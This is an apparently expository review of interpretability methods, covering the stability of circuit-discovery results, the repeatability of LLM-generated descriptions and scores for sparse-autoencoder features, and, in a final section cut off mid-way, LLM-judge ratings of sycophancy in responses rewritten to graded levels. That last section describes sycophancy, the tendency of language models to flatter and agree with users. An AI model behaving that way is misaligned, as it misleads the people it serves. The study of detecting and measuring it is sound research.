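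Two circuits of equal size share 72% of their edges if their index is 0.561, and 89% if it is 0.8. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap data sets. Only GPT-2 small on SVA meets this threshold, and its circuit has a single edge, so it had little room to vary.

The proposed bar is also stricter for small circuits. Replacing one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers the index to 0.75, while replacing 70 edges in a 700-edge circuit lowers it only to 0.82.

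The published means for bootstrapping and paraphrasing cover different tasks. On the five settings tested with all three kinds of change, the gap is wider, at 0.43 for bootstrapping and 0.80 for paraphrasing. Méloux and colleagues take this to mean that individual edges vary with the sample, while the general mechanism changes fairly little with rewording.

The comparison doesn't show that resampling disturbs a circuit more than rewording does, because something else probably differed too, such as the number or variety of the prompts. If two data sets have the same size and source, a bootstrap average varies about as much as an average over newly drawn prompts, so bootstrapping should not produce much less stable circuits than new data sets do. The circuits' errors also suggest another difference. On IOI, the Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs in the bootstrap condition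 but on only 15% with new data sets.

### Edge noise and the cut-off

In the ICML 2026 version of their study, Méloux and colleagues trace the unstable circuits to unstable edge scores. They computed exact scores for every edge of GPT-2 small on individual prompts from IOI and Greater-Than. The coefficient of variation across prompts was often near 0.5 for these exact scores and often above 1 for EAP scores. They conclude that averages of such scores are fragile.

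That does not follow from the CV alone, because averaging removes much of the variation. For independent prompts, the relative standard error of the mean is the CV divided by the square root of the number of prompts. With 100 prompts, a CV of 0.5 gives a standard error of 5% of the mean, and a CV of 1 gives 10%. With 1,000 prompts, the figures are 1.6% and 3.2%.

An error of 5% cannot remove an edge from the circuit if the edge's average score is twice the cut-off. But suppose only one place is left for two edges with true averages of 1.00 and 0.95. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, the weaker edge is selected about 23% of the time at a CV of 0.5 and 36% at a CV of 1. A circuit's stability therefore depends heavily on how many edges lie near the cut-off.

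Crowding need not be extreme to produce the observed overlap. Suppose 10 edges are always in the circuit and another 20 each have an even chance of being included, so the average circuit has 20 edges. Two runs then share about 15 of 25 distinct edges, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.6. That is close to the bootstrap mean of 0.561, even though half of the average circuit is the same in every run.

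Méloux and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say that averaging and selection can amplify small fluctuations, that borderline edges may explain some of the pattern, and that a measure giving more weight to important edges might reveal a stable core. Their data provide some evidence of such a core. Across 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, found with varying data and settings, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. Of these, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits and four in more than 80%.

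Selection can also turn one change into several, because when an edge drops out, any edge left without a path to the output is removed too. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) criticises the usual greedy selection for relying on local decisions and replaces it with an optimisation over the whole circuit. It also notes that if the sign of an edge's score is unstable, the score may simply be noisy.

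The CVs also need careful interpretation because they cover all edges, while the EAP-IG circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small has only 20. Most of the other edges presumably have little effect, so their mean scores are close to zero, where the CV is unreliable. The CVs of edges near the cut-off for inclusion in the circuit would be more informative.

Méloux and colleagues report that EAP scores generally have both a lower mean and a lower standard deviation than exact scores. EAP's CV is higher because the mean falls proportionally more than the standard deviation. If EAP simply added independent noise to the exact scores, the standard deviation would rise. EAP therefore seems to shrink many effects, perhaps because of flat gradients like the one in the example above.

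### Different settings, almost different circuits

Changing the method's settings can matter as much as changing the data. Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations on Llama-Instruct and compared each circuit with the median circuit, the most central of the seven. On Greater-Than, a configuration that combined scores with a median had an overlap of 0.086, with three of its 10 edges among the median circuit's 28. The overlap is low partly because the circuit is small, since even 10 edges that were all in the median circuit would score only 0.36. On IOI, a configuration that took gradients only at the clean and corrupted prompts shared one edge with the median circuit, for an overlap of 0.071.

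One suggested explanation is that the variants pick out different artefacts of noisy scores. Another possibility is that several circuits do the job equally well. Most of these circuits do have nearly the same error, but the errors are similar enough to be suspicious.

| Activity put into the excluded edges | Configurations | Error on Greater-Than | Error on IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the corrupted prompt | 5 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
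| Average | 1 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| Average for each position | 1 | 0.41 | 0.82 |

The five configurations in the top row produced circuits of 10 to 23 edges on Greater-Than and 3 to 12 on IOI, but the error stayed the same to two decimal places. The error depended more on what replaced the excluded edges than on which edges the circuit kept. In the base Llama model, even a circuit of 448 edges had an error of 0.59 on IOI, compared with 0.65 for one with seven. Most of these circuits may be too small to do much. An empty circuit would be a useful comparison, because if its error were also 0.69, disagreement among these circuits would be weak evidence about how Llama solves the task.

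How the prompts are corrupted also matters. In a further test on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. They varied the strength of the noise from 0.01 to 5, and the overlap between circuits was most variable at around 0.2. They point out that changing the strength also changes what the test measures, because the edges that respond to a small disturbance may not be the ones that respond to a large one.

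### Weighting gradients by how far the activity moves

Some of the instability comes from the estimates and can be reduced. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, introduced conductance-based EAP (CEAP), which changes how EAP-IG combines its gradients. If the input moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K equal steps, with activity a_k and gradient g_k at step k, the two scores are

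EAP-IG = (a_K − a_0) × (1/K) Σ g_k

CEAP = Σ g_k × (a_{k+1} − a_k)

EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, while CEAP weights each one by how much the edge's activity changes during the corresponding step. The two methods agree if the activity changes by the same amount at every step, but inside a network it usually doesn't.

The proof by Wu and colleagues uses an example with two edges whose effects add up. As the input moves in three equal steps, the first edge's activity goes from 0 to 1/3, 4/3 and then 5/3. Its gradients in those steps are 1, 0 and 1, so most of the change in its activity happens where it has no effect. The second edge's activity changes by 1 in each step, with a gradient of 1/3.

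| | First edge | Second edge |
|---|---|---|
| True change in the output | 2/3 | 1 |
| EAP-IG | 10/9 | 1 |
| CEAP | 2/3 | 1 |

EAP-IG ranks the first edge higher although the second has the larger effect. (The published proof gives EAP-IG scores of 10/3 and 3 because it omits a factor of 1/3, but the order is the same.) Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches. Edges in a real language model also feed into one another, so the theorem gives reason to expect better scores there but doesn't guarantee them.

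Wu and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models (a family of open models built for research), using the same three tasks. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits, treating each sentence template separately. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more. Since a stable circuit can still be wrong, they also checked how well the circuits reproduced the model's behaviour, and neither method was consistently better.

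Better scoring reduced the instability under resampling on the same model and data, which is fairly good evidence that part of this instability is estimation error. It is unclear how much of the instability in the Llama models better scoring would remove.

### Templates with almost no edges in common

Differences caused by rewording are harder to treat as noise. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement (SVA) prompts. The prompts came from templates such as "The [noun] from the [nouns]" and "The [nouns] that the [noun]". The circuits fell into two groups according to their template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them.

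Random error would not produce two groups that line up with the templates. The groups may instead reflect the position of the noun that differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. In some templates this noun is the last word, so the model can read whether it is singular or plural at the position where it has to predict the verb. In others the noun comes earlier, and attention heads have to move that information forward. The two kinds of template could easily require different edges. If they match the two groups, the circuits differ because the templates require different computations.

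The near-zero overlap is compatible with the 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues report for paraphrases, because Wu and colleagues selected a circuit for every prompt, while Méloux and colleagues averaged edge scores over a whole data set before selecting one. Suppose prompts from template A use edges 1 to 10 and prompts from template B use edges 11 to 20. Circuits from single prompts of different templates then have a Jaccard index of 0. But if every data set draws half its prompts from each template, averaging gives the same 20 edges each time, and the index is 1.

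The studies also differ in tasks and circuit sizes. The 0.799 figure excludes SVA, the task on which Wu and colleagues found the two groups. On that task, Méloux and colleagues' EAP-IG circuit for GPT-2 small has one edge. Wu and colleagues instead chose a size large enough to reproduce the model's behaviour fairly closely on average, and the target in one of their SVA examples was 826 edges.

Mixing templates can also produce a high CV. If an edge scores 3 on every prompt from one template and 1 on every prompt from another, and the data are split evenly, its mean is 2 and its CV is 0.5, even though its score is constant within each template. The CV near 0.5 for exact scores likewise comes entirely from differences in how the model processes the prompts, because exact patching has no estimation error.

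The 5% standard error can also be too small when prompts share templates. If 100 prompts come from only four templates and all the variation lies between templates, the average has a relative standard error of 0.5/√4, or 25%, as an estimate for new templates. Bootstrapping the prompts would not reveal this larger error, since it never introduces a new template.

Some tasks divide less cleanly than SVA. When Wu and colleagues sorted Greater-Than prompts by the tens digit of the year, most of the circuits formed a smooth continuum. On two coding tasks, circuits from different templates had average overlaps between 0.21 and 0.45, far above the 0.03 expected by chance for circuits of that size. Wu and colleagues had hoped that template circuits might merge in models trained to use few nonzero weights. Overlap between templates rose as the weights became sparser, but so did overlap between circuits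 for different tasks. On the task of closing a quotation mark, the sparse models still had less overlap between templates than ordinary models (at most 0.34, against 0.37).

Wu and colleagues argue that because a task can be worded in endless ways, it may be impossible to find one circuit that covers it, and changing a known circuit may not control the model on new wordings. The warning about control seems right. But a task with endless templates need not have endless circuits, and on SVA a long list of templates produced only two groups. A researcher might be able to find every group for a task, although there is currently no reliable way to know when all of them have been found.

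### Independent evidence from name order

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found the same kind of structure without patching. Their method, ACC++, uses a single pass through the model to trace which earlier components caused each attention head to attend where it did. They applied it to IOI prompts with 15 wordings and two name orders. The correct name comes first in "Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" and second when the prompt starts with "John and Mary" instead.

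In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed one cluster for each name order, with no clear effect of wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording. So a paraphrase that doesn't change one model's circuit may change another's, and a stability result for one model may not hold for others.

Franco and colleagues also found that, in GPT-2 small, one attention head that copies the answer to the output appears in the circuits for both name orders but receives quite different signals in each. When the correct name comes second, several earlier heads mark it with a signal that a language model labeled "second item in a parallel pair". That signal is useless when the correct name comes first, so GPT-2 small relies on more general cues instead. The automated labels are only suggestive, but the clusters do not depend on them.

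### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits with different edges may still compute the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) by exchanging circuits between conditions. Their main task was copying, in which the model should continue a sequence like "A B C D … A B C" with D. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data, added a mixed control condition, and extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models.

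In the largest model, two circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, and two from different bands had 0.366. By the proposed bar of 0.8, the circuits are very unstable in both cases. Yet when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on new data from the same band, it was about as accurate as on its own data, with a ratio between 0.990 and 1.017 in all five models. Edges that appeared only in one band's circuits helped on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own.

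In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on frequent words, but circuits found with frequent words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, since the circuits found with rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits found with frequent words.

Their test can also detect a real difference. They trained small models to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. They then disabled groups of components and confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts in six of the models. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

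Two circuits with an overlap of 0.385 can therefore perform the same computation, so overlap alone doesn't show whether two templates use different mechanisms. In the one exchange they report, Wu and colleagues used the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" on the prompt "The teachers the parent". The two circuits had 712 and 754 edges and shared about 164. The probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one was 0.12 in the full model and 0.07 with the prompt's own circuit. With the borrowed circuit it was −0.22, meaning the wrong form was more likely. The reverse exchange worked better, with a difference of 0.26 compared with 0.35 in the full model.

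The failed exchange suggests a real difference between these two prompts, but it tested only one pair, chosen as an illustration. Running the same test on many pairs, within and between templates, would show how much of the low overlap comes from different computations and how much from interchangeable edges. The evidence that templates matter is strong for SVA and IOI, where circuits group by template, and weaker where it consists only of a low Jaccard index.

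### Large errors from small denominators

Even a good circuit can look terrible on particular prompts. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness by comparing how much the output changes between the corrupted and clean prompts in the circuit and in the full model:

U = |1 − Q_circuit / Q_full|

Here Q is the change in the output measure, and a U of zero means the circuit reproduces the full model's change exactly. U was low for most prompts in one SVA template, but it reached about 20 for one prompt. For the same prompt, U was around 80 at another circuit size, although a circuit of just 31 edges gave 0.27.

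The trouble is the denominator. Here are two invented prompts on which the circuit misses by the same amount.

| | Q_full | Q_circuit | Gap | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.400 | 0.360 | 0.040 | 0.1 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.002 | 0.042 | 0.040 | 20 |

Prompt 2 looks 200 times worse because changing the prompt hardly affects the full model. Wu and colleagues found that prompts with a small Q_full tended to have a large U, even though the gap itself tended to be larger for prompts with a large Q_full. So the worst scores usually came from prompts on which the circuit's output was fairly close to the full model's.

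Dividing by Q_full is only part of the explanation, because U would stay constant if the gap shrank in proportion to Q_full. Wu and colleagues found that when the model responds more strongly, the most important edges grow much more than the many minor ones. A circuit of fixed size therefore leaves out a larger share of the total when the response is weak.

The CV has the same weakness when a circuit's error is small. In Méloux and colleagues' IOI results, the GPT-2 small circuits for paraphrased prompts had an error of about 1% and a CV of 0.40, while the Llama circuits in the bootstrap condition had an error of 66% and a CV of 0.08.

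To avoid extreme ratios, Wu and colleagues recommend adding up Q over all prompts before dividing. This gives prompts with a small response less influence, but it lets opposite errors cancel. For the two invented prompts, both sums are 0.402, so the combined unfaithfulness is zero even though the circuit was wrong on both. Dividing the sum of the absolute gaps by the total absolute response avoids both problems and gives 0.20.

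## Scores for machine-written descriptions of model features

A circuit shows which connections a model needs for a task. To find out what information those connections carry, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rebuilds the model's internal activity from a few active parts, called features. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as algebra or the names of diseases. An SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to inspect, so researchers have one language model describe each feature and another score the description. Papers that propose new kinds of SAE often cite a high average score as evidence that their features are easy to interpret.

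In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues tested whether these scores are repeatable. Rewording a description usually made little difference, but using different example passages could change a feature's score completely.

### From example passages to a score

One language model, the explainer, reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second, the scorer, uses the description to predict how the feature responds to a set of passages.

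OpenAI researchers introduced this procedure in 2023 for single neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied it to SAE features. GPT-4 read five 64-token passages, with the feature's activation on each token rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10, and suggested a description of the feature. GPT-3.5 then predicted the activation of every token in ten other passages, five that strongly activated the feature and five chosen at random. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

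The examples shown to the explainer affect its description. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found that descriptions based on the most strongly activating passages are often concise but miss the feature's other uses. Descriptions based on an even sample of strong and weak activations can be too broad to be useful. A low score can therefore mean that the feature has no simple meaning or that the explainer described it badly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* proposes scoring features without written descriptions, partly to avoid this ambiguity.

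Van der Ben and colleagues used four scores.

| Score | The scorer's task | Statistic | Value without skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict how strongly the feature activates | Correlation with actual activations | 0 |
| Detection | Say which passages activate the feature | AUC | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Say whether the marked tokens fit the description | AUC | 0.5 |
| Purity | Rate how clearly each passage shows the concept | Average precision | Share of passages that show it |

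The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Detection uses ten passages that activate the feature and ten that don't, and the scorer answers yes or no for each. If it answers yes for four of the activating passages and no for nine of the others, the AUC is (0.4 + 0.9)/2 = 0.65. With ten passages of each kind, the score can change only in steps of 0.05.

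For purity, the scorer rates each passage 0, 1 or 2, and the method discards the ambiguous 1s. It then ranks the remaining passages by the feature's activation. For each passage that shows the concept, it calculates the share of passages that show the concept, counting from the top of the ranking through that passage. Purity is the average of these shares. If only the passages ranked first, second and fourth show the concept, purity is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3 = 0.92.

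The scores favour different kinds of description. EleutherAI, the research group behind detection and fuzzing, points out that simulation can reward broad descriptions. If a feature responds to the word "stop" only in some contexts, a description that predicts it everywhere can still achieve a high correlation. Paulo and colleagues note a similar weakness in fuzzing, where a description that identifies the right tokens but not the right contexts can score well while doing worse on detection.

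### Four changes, one at a time

The tests used SAEs for two language models: Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model with 8 billion parameters. Van der Ben and colleagues aimed for about 250 randomly chosen active features per experiment. The explainer normally saw the ten passages of 32 tokens that activated the feature most. They then varied one part of the pipeline at a time:

- The corpus: the Pile (the mixed text on which the SAEs were trained), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub.
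- The draw: five random selections of ten passages from the 100 that activated the feature most.
- The explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- The wording: the original description and three paraphrases, scored on the same passages.

Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. A separate experiment compared three SAE architectures with the rest of the pipeline fixed.

### The intraclass correlation

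For these scores, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_within is the variance of a single feature's score between runs. Researchers have to estimate both variances. For k runs per feature, the simplest estimate is

ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W)

where W is the average variance of a feature's scores across runs, and B is k times the variance of the features' average scores.

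Suppose three features score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in one run and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 in the next. Their averages are 0.25, 0.55 and 0.85. The between-feature mean square (B) is 0.18, the within-feature mean square (W) is 0.005, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.95. If the features instead score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 in the first run and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 in the second, the six numbers are the same, but every feature averages 0.55, so B is zero and the ICC is −1.

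The ICC estimates a share of variance, which cannot be negative. The estimate can still fall below zero when the features' average scores differ less than expected from the variation between runs. If features had no lasting differences, slightly negative estimates would be about as common as slightly positive ones, so an ICC of −0.02 is best read as zero.

| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
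|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.028 | 0.151 | 0.076 | 0.122 |
| | Apertus | 0.155 | 0.414 | 0.018 | 0.110 |
| Draw | Pythia | −0.021 | 0.178 | 0.349 | −0.010 |
| | Apertus | −0.049 | 0.071 | 0.162 | −0.078 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.568 | 0.747 | 0.295 | 0.480 |
| | Apertus | 0.435 | 0.846 | 0.129 | 0.289 |
| Wording | Pythia | 0.860 | 0.824 | 0.240 | 0.650 |
| | Apertus | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.267 | 0.849 |

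Van der Ben and colleagues follow the convention that an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one of at least 0.75 is good. All 16 ICCs for corpus and draw are below 0.5. The contrast is sharpest for simulation, with values near zero across draws but 0.860 and 0.930 across paraphrases. The scorer therefore gives consistent predictions when the passages stay the same, and most of the instability comes from changing them.

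### Feature 2208

Pythia feature 2208 is an example of this instability. In the first, second and fourth draws, the explainer generated the same description, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but its simulation scores were 0.251, 0.729 and −0.008. The other two descriptions were also about algebra.

| Draw | Simulation, feature 2208 | Detection, feature 2208 | Average simulation, all features |
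|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.251 | 0.650 | 0.206 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.650 | 0.273 |
| 3 | 0.498 | 0.650 | 0.522 |
| 4 | −0.008 | 0.650 | 0.081 |
| 5 | −0.177 | 0.650 | −0.124 |

The feature's simulation scores have a mean of 0.259 and a standard deviation of 0.367, so the coefficient of variation (CV) is 142%. The standard deviation is a better summary than the CV here because simulation scores can be negative and their mean is fairly close to zero. The detection scores have a CV of zero, but they move in steps of 0.05, which would hide small changes.

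Van der Ben and colleagues use this feature to show that similar descriptions do not guarantee similar scores. They measured similarity by the cosine between the descriptions' embeddings, which averaged 0.964 for this feature. Across all Pythia features, it averaged 0.892 for different draws and 0.853 for different explainers, yet simulation scores were far less reliable across draws. Scoring therefore needs to be repeated even when the descriptions agree.

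### A shift shared by all the features

The last column of the table shows that four of feature 2208's five scores are within 0.09 of the average for all features in the same draw. Most of its decline in the last two draws was therefore not specific to this feature.

These averages vary far more between draws than they would if each feature's passages had been chosen independently. The scores within one draw have a standard deviation of roughly 0.25, so the average over 239 features should have a standard error of about 0.02, but the averages range from −0.124 to 0.522. The draws fall in the same order for Apertus, with averages from −0.128 to 0.459. Chance differences between passages are unlikely to produce the same pattern in two models.

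The cause is unclear. Average purity also changed a lot between draws, while average detection and fuzzing stayed almost constant. Simulation and purity depend on how strongly the feature activates on each passage, while detection depends only on whether it activates, so the way the pipeline selects or orders passages by activation may be responsible. For example, each draw may have used a single random seed that picked the same positions from every feature's ranked list.

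The shift affects the ICC because van der Ben and colleagues used the one-way form for draws, which counts a shift shared by all features as noise within each feature. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, call this form "invalid and misleading" when conditions differ systematically. They recommend comparing it with two other forms, one of which measures consistency and ignores shared shifts.

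The published ICCs are −0.021 for Pythia and −0.049 for Apertus. Combined with the published means and standard deviations, they give approximate consistency ICCs of 0.12 and 0.04. The shared shift accounts for roughly 47% of the variance within features in Pythia and 37% in Apertus. Simulation is still very unreliable for single features after this correction, but a large part of the apparent noise is a systematic effect that a better procedure might remove.

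### Overlap among the ten best features

People who use SAEs often want the most interpretable features, perhaps to inspect them or to steer a model with them. For this purpose, van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features in each pair of runs using the Jaccard index. They then divided the index by its approximate value for two random selections of k features from N:

J_chance = k / (2N − k)

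Lift = J_observed / J_chance

With 239 features and k = 10, the index expected by chance is 0.021. Two lists that share five features have an index of 0.33, which is a lift of about 16. Identical lists have a lift of about 47.

| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | Pythia | 0.82 | 2.09 | 6.19 | 1.68 |
| | Apertus | 0.97 | 0.99 | 4.52 | 2.22 |
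| Wording | Pythia | 28.2 | 42.9 | 9.3 | 42.9 |
| | Apertus | 43.8 | 43.8 | 12.1 | 30.2 |

For simulation scores, the ten best features in one draw predicted the ten best in another no better than ten features picked at random. A shift shared by all features cannot explain this, because it would leave the ranking unchanged. Across paraphrases, the Pythia lift of 28.2 means that about seven of the ten best features were the same.

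Detection's low lift is harder to interpret. The standard deviation of detection scores across features in a single draw is only about 0.05, or one step on the scale, so many features must tie. Which of them make the top ten then depends on how the software breaks ties.

### Stable averages

An average can be stable even if the individual scores are not, so a researcher who compares only averages can miss the instability. Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 over the five draws, although the ICC was only 0.178.

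Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the description test in SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE benchmarks, with five seeds on each of four SAEs. Each SAE's score was an average over 1,000 features, and its CV across seeds was between 0.2% and 0.5%. On one Gemma SAE, with the same 1,000 features each time, the average was 0.846 with a standard deviation of 0.002. If the features' errors are independent, the standard deviation for a single feature is √1000 times as large, or about 0.06.

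The same test can therefore be precise enough to compare two SAEs but too noisy to choose between two features. Chanin estimates that two single-run averages on that SAE must differ by about 0.016 to be reliably different. But averaging across features reduces only the errors that differ between features. Pythia's average simulation score moved by 0.65 between draws because the features' scores moved together, so adding more features would not have helped.

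### Shares of the variance

Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much of the variance came from each part of the pipeline and how much from the SAE architecture.

| Model | Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Simulation | 38% | 50% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| | Detection | 60% | 20% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| | Fuzzing | 48% | 11% | 11% | 29% | 0% |
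| | Purity | 24% | 63% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Apertus | Simulation | 39% | 47% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| | Detection | 46% | 17% | 9% | 13% | 15% |
| | Fuzzing | 29% | 8% | 6% | 57% | 0% |
| | Purity | 23% | 62% | 9% | 5% | 1% |

The table above uses figures from the paper's table, some of which differ from those in its text. In the text, for example, draws account for 59% of the variance for simulation on Pythia, and architecture accounts for at most 11% for any score on Apertus. The order of the sources is much the same in both. The shares in each row of the table add up to about 100%, which leaves nothing for lasting differences between features, although the statistical model includes a term for them. The shares are best read as parts of the variance from these five sources, not of all the variance in the scores.

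Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that comparing two architectures on one corpus and one draw cannot reliably attribute the difference to the architecture. Their data support this for simulation. The three Pythia architectures averaged 0.60, 0.68 and 0.76, a much narrower range than the five draws for one architecture produced. Using different draws for two SAEs could easily reverse their order, though using the same draws for both might cancel much of the shared shift.

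For other scores, the variance shares alone do not establish the conclusion. Comparisons of architectures use averages over many features, so variation that is independent between features mostly cancels out. The average detection score for Apertus varied by 0.005 between draws, while the architectures differed by 0.08.

There is a separate reason to doubt the gap between BatchTopK, which averaged 0.70, and the other two architectures, which averaged 0.62. BatchTopK itself averaged 0.70 in the wording experiment but 0.62 in the explainer experiment, although both used the same corpus, explainer and scorer. The experiments used different sets of features, which may explain the difference. If so, the choice of features had as large an effect as the choice of architecture.

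### When a low ICC is not a failure

The ICC depends on how much the features differ as well as on how much each feature's scores change. From the published figures for Pythia, the standard deviation within a feature is about 0.05 for detection across draws and 0.12 for simulation across paraphrases. These are about 5% and 6% of the range, since detection runs from 0 to 1 and simulation from −1 to 1. But the ICC is 0.178 for detection and 0.860 for simulation. Simulation looks far more reliable mainly because its scores vary much more across features.

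This makes detection a poor way to rank these features, but the scores themselves may not fluctuate a lot. A set that included some clearly uninterpretable features would probably give a higher ICC with the same amount of noise.

Fuzzing's low ICC may reflect guessing by the scorer. The average fuzzing score was only 0.53 to 0.57 on Pythia and about 0.52 on Apertus, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. If the scorer was mostly guessing, the ICC would be low however the descriptions were worded. Van der Ben and colleagues argue instead that a score that changes under paraphrasing is responding to wording rather than meaning, and they advise against relying on fuzzing alone. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found an average accuracy of 0.838 in stored fuzzing results for GPT-2 features, so the near-chance averages may be specific to the pipeline van der Ben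 and colleagues used.

Differences between corpora may also come from the feature itself. One Pythia feature responded to bacteria and infections in the Pile and to computer viruses in GitHub code. Its simulation scores were similar (0.874 and 0.793), perhaps because it represents a broader idea of infection. Another feature's description changed from products and services in the Pile to disclosures and directives on Wikipedia, and its score fell from 0.813 to 0.444. Either the feature has more than one use or the explainer described it incorrectly on one of the corpora.

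Van der Ben and colleagues point out that rankings also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. They take this as evidence of sampling noise, which seems right. A new corpus always brings new passages, so the corpus experiment includes noise from the choice of passages. Separating that noise from the effect of the corpus itself would require several draws from each corpus.

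### The fixed scorer

The experiments all used Gemini Flash as the scorer, which made them easier to compare, but they cannot show how much another scorer would change the results. *C²R* (2026), which introduces a method for training SAEs, scored descriptions with both GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. The correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the training method. This is encouraging, but the two models come from the same company and may have many of the same tendencies.

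Gemini Flash wrote the paraphrases that it scored, which could make the scores look more stable than they are. Van der Ben and colleagues checked this by having GPT-4o-mini write the paraphrases instead. The ICC fell from 0.860 to 0.797 for simulation and from 0.650 to 0.459 for purity, but rose from 0.824 to 0.868 for detection. The main result for simulation and detection does not depend on which model wrote the paraphrases.

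None of the experiments had the scorer judge the same description and passages twice, so all the results include any randomness in its answers. This randomness must be fairly small for simulation and detection, because their high ICCs across paraphrases already include it, but it could account for much of the instability in fuzzing.

### The proposed stability check

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring before using it to compare SAEs. A researcher runs the pipeline several times, varying one factor and keeping everything else fixed. This factor is preferably the random draw, because varying it takes the fewest resources. If the ICC is below 0.5 or the top-k lift is below 2, they advise against using the score for comparisons between papers, or at least recommend caution. Their own five-draw experiment on Pythia took about 6,000 language-model calls and six hours.

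The lift threshold is very lenient. With 250 features and k = 10, a lift of 2 means that two top-ten lists share fewer than one feature on average. Purity on Apertus passes the threshold across draws with a lift of 2.22, although its ICC is −0.078. The threshold's meaning also depends on the number of features. With only 15 features, chance already gives an index of 0.5, so identical lists would only reach a lift of 2. The number of shared features is easier to interpret and would be worth reporting too.

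The ICC threshold has the opposite problem, since a score can fail it because its values are similar across features. Reporting the standard deviation within features would help distinguish this from real noise. Reporting the average for each draw would also make a shared shift, like the one in the simulation scores, easy to spot.

Van der Ben and colleagues say that passing both thresholds is a minimum condition for a reliable comparison and does not establish validity. Chen shows why with fuzzing. In the stored GPT-2 results, passages with wrong marks usually had more marked tokens than passages with correct marks. A rule given the number of marks in the wrong passages, but not the description, reached an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models. A flaw like this adds no variance if it is present in every run, so a stability check cannot detect it. The check also cannot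 show whether an SAE has learned anything about the model, since SAEs trained on random, untrained networks can score nearly as well as ordinary ones.

Van der Ben and colleagues also propose a checklist of what papers should report: the corpus and its size, how many activating examples the explainer was given and how they were selected, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. The list does not include the scorer's name and version, although every score depends on that model.

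## Ratings by a language model at several temperatures

Researchers often have a language model, called a judge, rate text that another model wrote. The judge samples its rating. Temperature can therefore change the rating even when the text stays the same, whereas it could change the Influence Score only by changing the text.

In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a language model's ratings of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users and agree with them. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1, the spread of repeated ratings grew about fifteenfold, but the correlation between the ratings and the known level of sycophancy hardly changed.

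### Levels made by rewriting

Bohacek and colleagues know the level of each response because they had Llama 3.1 8B produce the levels in order. They gave it prompts in which invented users describe themselves and ask for an opinion. In one, a construction worker who loves traditional country music asks whether the genre should keep to its roots. Llama first wrote a balanced answer, which is level 0. It then made the answer more sycophantic in three successive rewrites, which are levels +1, +2 and +3. Three rewrites in the dismissive direction gave levels −1, −2 and −3.

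Each level is therefore the number of rewrites, and the steps between levels were very uneven. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the responses on a scale from −10 (extreme rejection) to +10 (extreme sycophancy).

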